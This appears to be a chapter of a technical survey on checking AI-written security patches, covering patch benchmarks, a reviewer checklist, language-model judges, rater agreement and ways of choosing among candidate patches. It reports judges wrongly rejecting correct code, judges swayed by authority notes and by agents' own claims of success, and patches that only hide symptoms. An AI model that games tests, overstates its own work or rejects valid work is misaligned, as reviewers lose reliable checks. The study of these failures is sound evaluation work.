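A close match doesn't prove that a model remembered the patch. Many memory flaws need a simple bounds check, and there are few ways to write one. The agents could also explore the whole project and test their work, so they may have reached the developers' solution independently. The 25% is therefore better read as the share of patches that could have come from memory.

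PatchBench makes memorised fixes harder to use by moving each flaw into a newer version of its project, then renaming variables and restructuring the surrounding code until the old patch no longer applies. Almost no patches exceeded the 0.75 threshold on these tasks.

### Patches from the AI Cyber Challenge

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to plant new flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this for its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched for and patched flaws in C and Java projects without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran two simpler patching agents on the competition's 63 flaws, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers checked that each patched program compiled, resisted the PoC and passed its tests. At least two experts then read the patches that passed.

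The experts found that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other agent (46%) were wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of iterations. In a Java library for compressed files, attackers could use links inside an archive to reach other folders. One patch turned each relative link into an absolute path, when it should have checked where the link led without changing it.

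The more accurate competition systems got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. These systems tested patches against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program, or asked a model to reconsider the fix. Because the systems also differed in many other ways, we can't tell from the competition how much each check helped. The winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), gives a lower success rate. Its system produced plausible patches for 42 flaws, and the organisers gave credit for 31 of them after inspecting the patches by hand.

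### The 1Password study and its critics

1Password, which sells password and access management software, reports a much lower success rate in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026, revised in October). Its researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws, in software such as Linux and Chrome, that needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080 in total.

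| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile. For example, Spring AI, a Java framework, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Many patches neutralized certain characters in the text but kept the dangerous component, although a safer one was available.

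Some prompts gave the model correct information about the flaw, and others deliberately gave it a wrong cause or a wrong fix. Clean fixes rose to 31% with correct information and fell to 15% with incorrect information. A reviewer should therefore check both the patch and the diagnosis given to the model that wrote it.

The security firm Trail of Bits objected to this design. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the firm pointed out that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. It also found that 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. 1Password replies that it wanted to model the limits a developer might plausibly work under, including default settings and cost, but accepts that these limits may have reduced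 the agents' performance.

The grading is a bigger problem. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), points out several admissions in the original paper. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their grades agreed with the researchers' in only 65.9% of the cases that people reviewed. For the Linux flaw, the "correct" answer given to the graders contained a bug that the kernel's maintainers fixed one commit later. The same bug appeared in 248 generated patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

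This error made the patches look better than they were, while the misleading prompts made them look worse. The 26.0% is therefore a rough figure even for these six flaws. The study also does not compare the patches with human-written ones, and the Linux maintainers' own first fix was faulty.

Both sides have commercial interests. 1Password launched a research team with this paper, and the team's web page shows the headline figures alongside offers for the company's products. Trail of Bits makes an automatic patching system. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching initiative and previously employed all three of the paper's writers. These interests are a reason to examine the released patches, but not to dismiss either side's findings.

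### Why other benchmarks report much higher rates

*PatchEval-Verified* (2026) reports far more favourable results. It contains 230 publicly known flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. Codex fixed 83.9% of them on the first attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.3% with GPT-5.5, one of the two models that 1Password tested.

The best result on the original benchmark, *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much lower, at 23.0% on the same number of runnable tasks. Models improved a great deal in between, but the maintainers also rewrote some of the security tests, which had been too closely tied to the developers' fix and rejected valid alternatives. The same problem affected *cve bench* (2026), which tests models on 20 flaws. After its developer corrected five security tests that had rejected valid fixes, each model's score rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

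| | PatchEval-Verified | PatchBench | 1Password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 230, reported from 2015 to 2025 | 213, moved into newer code and altered | 6, disclosed shortly before the study |
| Difficulty | mixed | fix lies outside the crash report | fix needs changes in several places |
| Main check | is the flaw still exploitable? | many crashing and harmless inputs, unit tests | models compare the patch with the real fix |
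| Blocked the supplied exploit | at least 83.9% | 97.2% | 86% |
| Counted as a success | 83.9% | 59.2% | 26.0% |

The first two columns give the best agent's result, and the last gives an average over both models. The 86% figure is from Trail of Bits.

The three sources mostly agree that current models can usually block a known exploit. Their results differ much more when a study also checks for other routes to the flaw and for damage to the rest of the program. *PatchEval-Verified* has stronger exploit tests than the original, but it doesn't compare the program's output on thousands of harmless inputs. *ExploreRepair* (2026) found that only 176 of the 230 tasks came with both an exploit test and a unit test suite, so many may have no check for broken features.

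Part of the gap must also come from the tasks. A missing check on a web address in a Python program is usually easier to fix than a memory flaw that spans several parts of Chrome. The older fixes are also more likely to be in the models' training data. No study seems to have applied PatchBench's checks to PatchEval's flaws, which would show how much of the gap comes from the checks and how much from the tasks.

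A reviewer can reasonably use the 83.9% to estimate how often a good agent will stop a known attack on an ordinary web program, but shouldn't treat it as the chance that the patch is safe to release.

### A checklist for reviewing a security patch

These steps need only the vulnerable program, the report, the PoC and the patch. The examples return to the shop's invoice folder.

1. **Reproduce the flaw.** Run the PoC on the old program, with a sanitizer if the flaw involves memory, and confirm that it fails in the way the report describes. Run it more than once. One AIxCC flaw caused a crash only on the second run.

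2. **Write down the cause before reading the patch.** For the shop, the cause is that a file name can lead outside the `invoices` folder. Check this diagnosis against the code, because the report may be wrong.

3. **See whether the patch removes that cause.** If it only adds a check where the program crashed, ask how the bad value got there. A local check may be enough, but the reviewer should be able to explain why no other route needs one.

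4. **Look for the same mistake elsewhere.** Search for other callers of the vulnerable function and for similar code. The shop may use the same code to open receipts. In one AIxCC project, the same overflow occurred at five places in a single function.

5. **Try to get round the patch.** Fuzz the old program, starting from the PoC, and run every crashing input on the patched one. For flaws that don't cause crashes, vary the attack by hand or with a model, as `2026/../../settings.txt` does. Whoever does this should read the patch first, since an attacker will. Keep some of the successful inputs from the author model so that they can serve as held-out tests for its next attempt.

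6. **Decide what the PoC should produce now.** Use the documentation or the program's established behaviour, and test for that result. The shop should refuse `../settings.txt` with an error, while PHP should return ten numbers.

7. **Test harmless inputs that reach the changed code.** Compare the old and patched programs and run the full test suite. If a patch refuses every name with two dots in a row, a customer can no longer download `march..pdf`.

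8. **Read the patch for suspicious shortcuts.** These include deleted features and assertions, much larger memory buffers, fixed limits on loops, and early returns that hide an error.

9. **Check for new flaws.** Run a static analysis tool and have someone who knows that part of the program read the change. If the developers have already published a fix, compare the patch with it, but check for later corrections too. A patch that matched the first Linux fix would have copied its bug.

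## Asking a model to judge the patch

Many of the checks so far end with someone reading the patch, and few projects have enough people to read every patch. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the bug report and the patch in a person's place and labels the patch valid or invalid. Unlike a test, it can assess whether the patch removes the cause of the bug or only hides the symptom. But it usually does this without running the program, so it can be wrong about both what the code does and what it should do.

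### What the judge sees

The simplest judge gets the report and the patch in a single request. That is enough for the web shop's page counter, where a reader can work out from `items // per_page + 1` that 20 items give 3 pages. It isn't enough for the quantity box, where the patch returns 0 for text that isn't a number. That would be a valid fix if the order form showed an error for a quantity of 0. The form shows no error, but the judge needs the form's code to determine this.

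Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, measured how much extra context helps a model judge patches. They used 200 patches that an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The judge saw each patch alongside the reference patch and had to predict whether the two would give the same test results. Judges that explored the repository could read the tests, but none could run the project's code.

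| What the judge did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and both patches | 80.0% correct | 86.0% correct |
| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explored it and filled in a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For comparison, a program that only measured how similar the two patches' text was got 73% right. Exploring the repository barely changed Opus 4.5's accuracy, and its first three scores are within three patches of each other. The structured argument helped much more. Before reaching a conclusion, the judge had to state what each patch changes, trace every test through the code, and give a counterexample if the results would differ.

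One pair of patches shows why this works. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year in Django, and one called `format(year, "04d")`. Without the template, the judge assumed this was Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the same Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the patch would have raised an error.

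On 170 pairs that Ugare and Chandra had chosen to be difficult, the template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but required almost three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On non-equivalent pairs it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the judge still missed about one in six of them.

These scores are probably higher than a live reviewer would get, because the judge knew the correct fix and only had to compare each patch with it. The same may be true of a judge in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which agreed with people's comparisons of patches for kernel crashes about 90% of the time.

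Some researchers train a model to judge patches. According to *Dockerless* (2026), earlier judges of this kind score a patch from a fixed prompt, without looking at the rest of the repository. *Dockerless* introduces one that explores the repository with tools before scoring the patch. It doesn't run the project, which saves the work of installing each project's dependencies. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) says that such judges are cheap to run but can be less reliable than tests and may react to a patch's style instead of its behaviour.

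A judge can return a verdict or a score. With a score from 0 to 100, the reviewer can choose the cut-off. Raising it from 50 to 90 lets fewer invalid patches through but also rejects more valid ones. This is useful only if valid patches tend to score higher, so someone has to check the scores against a set of patches that people have already assessed. Other judges compare two patches and name the better one, which may still be invalid.

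### How far people agree

Researchers usually grade a model judge against human reviewers, who don't always agree with each other. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to assess 189 patches from eight older repair tools. Five developers assessed each patch. They saw the reference patch, the source files and the failing tests, and were asked whether the generated patch was equivalent to the reference. They could also answer that they didn't know.

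All five gave the same yes or no answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62%). Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises this to 155 patches (82%), and 187 patches had a majority answer.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

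Suppose two reviewers each accept 80 of 100 patches. If their choices were unrelated, they would both accept about 64 patches and both reject about 4, so chance would give 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

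In the study by Le and colleagues, agreement between pairs of developers had an average kappa of 0.69. Their job was easier than most reviewers' because they only had to compare each patch with a known fix. Wu and colleagues add that none of these developers maintained the projects, so their agreement doesn't show that they knew what the maintainers wanted.

Agreement was much lower when reviewers had to decide for themselves what counts as valid. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with 52 patches for five bugs that sanitizers had found in Google's code. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug. Three of the Google researchers each read the bug reports and the developers' fixes, wrote their own criteria for a valid fix, and judged all 52 patches. Their multi-rater kappa was only 0.31. They disagreed about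 the causes of the bugs, about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and about requirements other than correct behaviour. Sometimes one of them had misunderstood the code.

The raters then judged the patches again using a colleague's criteria. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 when one person judged the same patches with two different sets of criteria, and between 0.53 and 0.84 when two people used the same set. The criteria therefore seem to have mattered more than the rater, although five bugs are a small sample. Finally, the three raters agreed on a template and wrote shared criteria for each bug. Three new people used these on the same patches and reached a kappa of 0.66.

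### Google's judge with written criteria

Shi and colleagues then gave criteria of this kind to a model judge. Their template has sections for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. In their example, a program reads a variable that was never given a value. A valid patch must set the variable to the value that means "unset", do so where the program declares the variable, and leave the test unchanged. The requirement to set the value at the declaration is debatable, because setting the same value in every constructor (the code that creates each object) would also stop the error.

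Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria for 50 bugs from the bug reports and the known fixes. One person then revised each draft and another checked the changes. They altered 44 of the 50 drafts, and the typical edit was 14% of the draft's length. Most edits were deletions. In 31 drafts, the criteria included requirements that a correct fix doesn't need to meet, such as extra tests or the smallest possible change. Ten drafts followed the developers' fix too closely, and nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis.

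Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge. It received the bug report, one patch and the revised criteria, and returned a verdict with a justification. Three of the researchers independently labelled the same 115 patches using the same criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, according to the raters | 41 | 3 | 44 |
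| Invalid, according to the raters | 22 | 49 | 71 |

The judge's recall was 41/44, or 0.93, and its precision was 41/63, or 0.65. It agreed with the raters on 90 of the 115 patches (78%). Agreement by chance would have been 49%, so kappa was 0.57. In the precision formula, r is 0.93 and f is 0.31, so the odds that a patch is valid triple when the judge accepts it. This raises the share of valid patches from 38% among all the patches to 65% among those accepted.

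The model's rejections were more reliable than its acceptances, and 49 of the 52 patches it rejected were invalid. A team could use such a judge to discard patches before people read the rest, but not as the only check before a release.

The judge erred most often on patches that the raters had also disagreed about. The raters initially disagreed on 34 patches and eventually called 25 of them invalid. The judge accepted 14 of those 25 (56%), but only 8 of the 46 invalid patches on which the raters had been unanimous (17%). It made 25 errors overall. Unnecessary changes caused nine of them, and in another ten the judge overlooked a requirement, which was also the raters' most common mistake.

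Shi and colleagues repeated the test with other kinds of guidance. The counts in the last three rows follow from the recall and precision they report.

| Guidance for the judge | Valid patches accepted (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | r/f | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria revised by people | 41 | 22 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Unrevised criteria | 29 | 19 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Unrevised criteria, drafted without the template | 36 | 35 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
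| Reference patch only | 37 | 29 | 2.1 | 0.39 |

The judge rejected a third of the valid patches when it used unrevised criteria, often because those patches solved the problem differently from the developers. When it had only the reference patch, it accepted more of the valid patches but also 41% of the invalid ones.

The comparison favored the revised criteria because the raters used them too. If one of the requirements was wrong, the judge and the raters would have made the same mistake, which would appear in the table as agreement.

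A reviewer of a new patch also has no known fix to draw the criteria from, so they would have to use the bug report and the old code, as with the list of expected behaviours for the quantity box. Those criteria would probably be worse. In Ma and colleagues' study, formal specifications written without the fix were often incomplete. The figures of 0.93 and 0.65 are therefore probably optimistic for live use. They also come from one company's sanitizer bugs, one repair system and one model.

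Revising the criteria is most worthwhile when each bug has many patches, and Google had generated 20 per bug. A maintainer with a single patch might need as long to revise the criteria as to review the patch, and the study did not measure the time saved.

The judge rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 generated patches that had passed their tests. About 61% of these rejections were for breaking a specific requirement in the criteria, often one about coding style or design, so the patch may still have worked. Five justifications mentioned compilation errors in patches that had already compiled and passed the test. With a test log, the judge could have ruled out these errors.

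### Judges that reject correct code

Google's judge accepted too many patches, but other judges are too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks from three collections. Each task came with a correct function and a buggy one. The models saw the task description and one function, but no tests, and answered whether the function met the description. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected function.

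These are the results for the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval, a collection of 164 tasks:

| Judge | Correct functions rejected: verdict only | Correct functions rejected: with explanation and fix | Buggy functions accepted: verdict only | Buggy functions accepted: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
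| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Jin and Chen call this *overcorrection*. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o rejected four more buggy functions but also 77 more correct ones. Its false rejection rate also rose on the other two collections, from 35.9% to 87.9% on one and from 35% to 60% on the other.

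The effect is less certain for some of the other models. The paper reports a second set of results for the long prompt, as the baseline for another experiment. In that set, Gemini rejects 25.0% of the correct HumanEval functions instead of 34.1%, which is slightly below its rate with the short prompt, and Claude rejects 46.0% instead of 36.0%. Differences of about ten points between prompts could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-4o's increase is far too large for that.

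Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the reason was an alleged logic error in the code, often without an example to prove it. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task, 13% cited an error at a boundary that the code handled correctly, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A model can correctly reject a patch but explain the problem poorly. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy function, its explanation described the symptom correctly at least 94% of the time but identified the type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the collection. GPT-4o also graded these explanations. An author model that receives a poor explanation may fix the wrong thing.

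None of the five models is among the strongest of 2026, and short functions are easier to describe completely than changes to a large project. Asking a judge for reasons can still work. Google's judge had to justify its verdicts and wrongly rejected only 3 of 44 valid patches, while the structured argument in Ugare and Chandra's study mostly reduced false alarms. One likely reason for the difference is that the long prompt makes the model give a verdict and then defend it, whereas the structured argument requires evidence before the conclusion. Google's judge also had a list of what to look for, which left less room to invent requirements. These explanations are untested because the studies used different models and tasks.

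### Notes that sway the judge

A judge may also respond to information unrelated to whether the code works. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested this on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems. One answer in each pair was correct, and the judge had to choose the better one. The researchers added a note about the first answer, for example that it followed an expert handbook, without changing the code. They ran each comparison in both orders, so the note sometimes favoured the correct answer and sometimes the wrong one.

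These are the accuracies on the 2,409 pairs about repairing code, for two small open models:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, second correct | Qwen3-4B, first correct | Qwen3-4B, second correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 82.8% | 26.5% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Has a confident, constructive tone | 93.0% | 12.7% | 83.6% | 73.8% |
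| Is long and detailed | 51.2% | 61.7% | 69.2% | 81.3% |

Without any note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B preferred whichever answer came first, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better when the correct answer came second. Notes claiming authority or confidence made both models more likely to choose the first answer. Notes calling that answer long and detailed made them less likely to choose it, although people often worry that judges prefer longer answers.

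Asking the judge again doesn't reveal this kind of error. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict in 66% of the repair cases without a note, and in 87% when the note mentioned a confident tone. The note made it more consistent by making it ignore the code. Qwen3-4B gave a usable answer for only about 42% of the repair pairs, so its accuracies are based only on those.

Zhao and colleagues also report results for an unnamed version of GPT and conclude that commercial judges are affected too. They tested this model only with the note on the correct answer. For each of the eleven notes and three types of task, its change in overall accuracy is identical to Qwen3-4B's, to a hundredth of a percentage point. Two different models would not produce 33 identical changes, so the GPT results should not count as evidence until someone repeats them. The reliable figures therefore cover only models with three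 or four billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

Newer judges may be harder to sway. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge patches from 21 agents on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with or without the agent's final message describing its work. Li expected the message to make the judges accept more failed patches but detected no such effect. An agent's summary is a weaker cue than a note about an expert handbook, so this result doesn't show that large models ignore every cue.

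The reviewer can easily hide irrelevant information from the judge, such as the author's name and any praise of the patch. This also makes it harder for a judge to favour its own model's work. If the judge compares two patches, the reviewer should present them in both orders and treat a choice that changes with the order as undecided.

### Judging patches by stronger models

The main part of Li's study tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same when the model writing the patches improves. The patches came from 35 versions of one simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, most of them running on different models. Each version had attempted the same 250 issues. The three judges saw only the project's name, the issue and the patch, and returned a verdict with a probability. All three gave verdicts on 8,743 patches, and Li compared these verdicts with the benchmark's test results.

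The judges accepted more of the failed patches when a stronger agent had written them. Li compared failed patches for the same task, so differences in which tasks the agents failed do not fully explain this. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, gave the same result, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between how good the agent was and how many of its failed patches the judges accepted (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The gap between r and f also narrowed as the agents improved, so the judges became worse at telling good patches from bad.

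One explanation is that a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. Another is that some of these patches are valid, since the benchmark's tests are sometimes too strict. A strong agent makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its failures could come from overly strict tests, and judges would be right to accept those patches. No one has yet had people independently review the disputed patches, so how much of the effect this explains is unknown. Either way, a team that starts using a stronger author model can't assume that its judge's old error rates still apply, and should check the judge against people's verdicts on the new model's patches.

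### Letting the judge run code

A judge that can run code can test its own objections. Jin and Chen tried a version of this to reduce overcorrection. When a judge rejected a function and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the task description. The software overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix failed, or if both passed and behaved the same on the extra tests, since the fix was then unnecessary. If only the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the judge could reconsider up to twice.

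On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct functions that were rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. The share of buggy functions that were accepted rose slightly, for example from 1.9% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method would be less reliable on a real patch. Jin and Chen were able to use the benchmark's own tests, which the correct functions pass by design. A plausible patch has already passed the reviewer's tests, so only the extra tests could support a rejection, and the software would overturn many justified rejections.

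The judge's proposed fix is still useful for finding an input on which the fix and the patch disagree. Suppose a judge rejects the faulty page counter and suggests rounding up instead. The patch and the suggested fix give the same page count for 25 items but different counts for 20, where only the fix matches the old program. No customer complained about the old count for 20 items, so the rejection is justified. If the judge can't find any input that separates its fix from the patch, the rejection may be based on how the code is written, or on a fault that doesn't exist.

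The agents in Yao and colleagues' audit also turned their objections into tests, but they could check those tests against the reference patch, which a judge reviewing a patch before deployment doesn't have. No published study seems to compare the same judge with and without the ability to run the project's code, so it isn't clear how many of the errors described in this section running the code would prevent.

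## Choosing among several candidate patches

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write a different patch each time it gets the same bug report. Many repair systems therefore generate dozens of patches per bug to raise the chance that at least one is valid. But the project can only apply one patch, so the system also needs a way to choose among them.

The method used to choose among candidate patches can greatly affect how many tasks a model resolves. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reports that an open model resolved 20.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt each. With 16 attempts, at least one patch passed the hidden tests on 42.8% of the tasks. A perfect selection method would therefore have doubled the score, while the study's method raised it to 32.0%.

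### Agentless from start to finish

Agentless, the system that wrote the patches in Ahmed and colleagues' study of test overfitting, follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it is easy to see where selection comes in. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, ran it with GPT-4o on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, it works like this:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's file names, and names the files most likely to need a change. A separate search looks for code that resembles the issue's text. Agentless combines the results and keeps three files.
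2. The model sees an outline of these files, with only the headers of their classes and functions, and picks the relevant ones. It then reads those in full and names the places to edit. Agentless repeats this last choice to get four sets of places.
3. The model writes ten patches for each set, or 40 in total.
4. The model writes 40 reproduction tests. Agentless runs them on the old code, drops those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
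5. Agentless runs the project's own tests on the old code. The model removes any passing test that a correct fix might have to break, and the others become the regression tests. Only the patches with the fewest regression failures stay in the pool.
6. Agentless drops the patches that fail the reproduction test. If they all fail, it ignores this test.
7. Agentless removes comments and differences in spacing from the remaining patches, and submits the version that occurs most often.

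Agentless fixed 77 of the 300 issues with the vote in step 7 alone. Adding the regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction test raised it to 96. For 126 issues, the pool contained a patch that passed the hidden tests, so the selection steps failed to pick such a patch for 30 of them.

The reproduction tests helped most, although many were wrong. Agentless found a test that showed the bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of these tests showed the issue as resolved after Xia and colleagues applied the reference patch. Step 6 limits the harm from wrong tests, because a test that rejects every candidate has no effect.

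Agentless fixed 80 issues with four patches per issue and 96 with 40, but the number levelled off after that. Once a majority has formed, a few new patches can't change the result of the vote, even if they are valid.

Agentless submits a patch even when every candidate has failed the reproduction test. *PatchPilot* (2025) criticises Agentless's fixed sequence of steps because the system can't go back and revise its patches after such a failure. A reviewer should therefore ask which checks the selected patch passed, since it may only be the most common patch among 40 failing candidates.

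### Counting votes by text or by behaviour

Voting depends on which patches count as the same. Suppose a model writes ten patches for the web shop's page counter:

| New code | Patches | Pages for 20 items | Pages for 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| `items // per_page + 1` | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page` | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| `math.ceil(items / per_page)` | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `-(-items // per_page)` | 1 | 2 | 3 |

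Six of the ten patches round up correctly, but they do it in three different ways. A vote on the patches' text, like the one in Agentless, therefore picks the faulty patch, which gets four votes while the most common correct version gets three.

*CodeT* (2022) introduced a method for choosing among candidate programs. The model writes a set of programs and, separately, a set of tests. The method runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group ranks higher if it has more programs and if they pass more tests. The method returns any program from the top group.

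For the page counter, suppose the model writes four tests. Three are correct (25 items give 3 pages, 20 give 2 and 30 give 3), and one wrongly expects 3 pages for 20 items. The four faulty patches pass two tests, the one for 25 items and the wrong one. The six good patches pass the three correct tests. They are the larger group and pass more tests, so the wrong test does not prevent a good patch from being chosen.

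*CodeT* assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that incorrect programs rarely behave alike. But adding one page to every count is an easy mistake. If the model had made it seven times out of ten and had written most of its tests to expect the same wrong counts, *CodeT* would have selected the wrong group. *EGSS* (2026) describes the main danger of voting on patches as several attempts converging on the same plausible but incorrect fix.

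Grouping by behaviour also takes many test runs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT with up to 500 generated tests per problem on short functions, but cut this to 100 for longer problems because of the computation required. On a large project, where a single test run can take minutes, running 100 tests on each of 40 patches would be slow.

Votes can also split when copies of the same fix differ in whether they include a test. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a system in which only some patches come with a reproduction test. One of its selectors groups patches by both the fix and the presence of a test. If four patches contain the same fix but only two have a test, they count as two groups of two and can lose to three copies of a worse fix. Another selector avoids this by counting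 votes for the fix alone. It then prefers a copy that has a test and, after that, the one with fewer lines.

### Ranking by tests and by trained scores

Another approach gives each candidate one point for every generated test it passes. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R2E-Gym* with an open model that resolved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. They generated 26 patches per task and excluded any that did worse on the regression tests than the best candidate. Choosing the patch with the most points for each task resolved 43.7% of them, although the 26 patches included a passing one for 64.4%.

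Ties were a large part of the problem. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the leading valid and invalid patches. Some tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic tests, passed invalid patches and failed valid ones. They were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some tasks.

A trained scorer breaks ties because its scores can take any value between 0 and 1. To build one, the SWE-Gym researchers collected 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed attempts by coding agents. Each record included the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output. They trained a language model to read a record and answer yes or no to whether the attempt had succeeded. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

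**score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))**

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts produced the 32.0% mentioned above.

With eight attempts per task, a scorer trained on records from both the target agent and other models reached 27%, while one trained only on records from Claude and GPT models levelled off at about 22%. A team that changes the model that writes its patches may therefore have to retrain its scorer.

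Jain and colleagues trained a similar scorer, and the patches it chose resolved 42.8% of their tasks. When they gave it only the final patch, without the rest of the record, this fell to 37.6%. They conclude that the scorer relies on the agent's account of its own work. In one failed attempt on SymPy, it gave most weight to passages in which the agent said the fix worked. But the record also contains the output of any tests the agent ran, which is real evidence about the patch, so the drop doesn't show that the scorer relied only on the agent's claims.

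The two methods worked better together. Jain and colleagues kept only the candidates with the highest trained scores, removed those with extra regression failures, and added each remaining candidate's trained score to its number of passed tests. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Tests passed | Trained score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| B | 7 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| C | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

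If the rule keeps only the two patches with the highest trained scores, it eliminates C, which would otherwise win because of one toxic test. A and B pass the same number of tests, so the trained score breaks the tie in favor of B.

This combination resolved 51.0% of the tasks. It resolved 49.8% without the initial cut by trained score, and 47.4% with regression tests but no generated tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* also found that generated tests worked better when combined with another method, in this case a judge that follows written criteria.

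A method can rank candidate patches well without showing whether the top one is good enough to use. If the best of 26 patches scores 0.3, all 26 may be bad. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that researchers should also measure how well a scorer classifies individual patches and whether its scores are calibrated. If they are, about 30% of the patches that score 0.3 are valid.

### Asking a judge to compare candidates

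A model judge can compare candidates two at a time. Judging every pair in a pool of 40 patches takes 780 comparisons, or 1,560 if it compares each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament takes only 39, but a single mistake can eliminate the best patch. It makes sense to run tests first and use the judge only on the patches that pass.

Comparing patches directly can help when tests no longer separate the candidates. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) tested two repair tools, Kumushi and Codex, on 178 security flaws in C and C++ programs. Kumushi produced plausible patches for 152 of them and Codex for 153, with 144 in common, so the automatic checks could not show which tool was better. Under the study's rules for comparing two patches, one that repairs the cause ranks above one that only stops the reported crash, and unrelated changes count against a patch.

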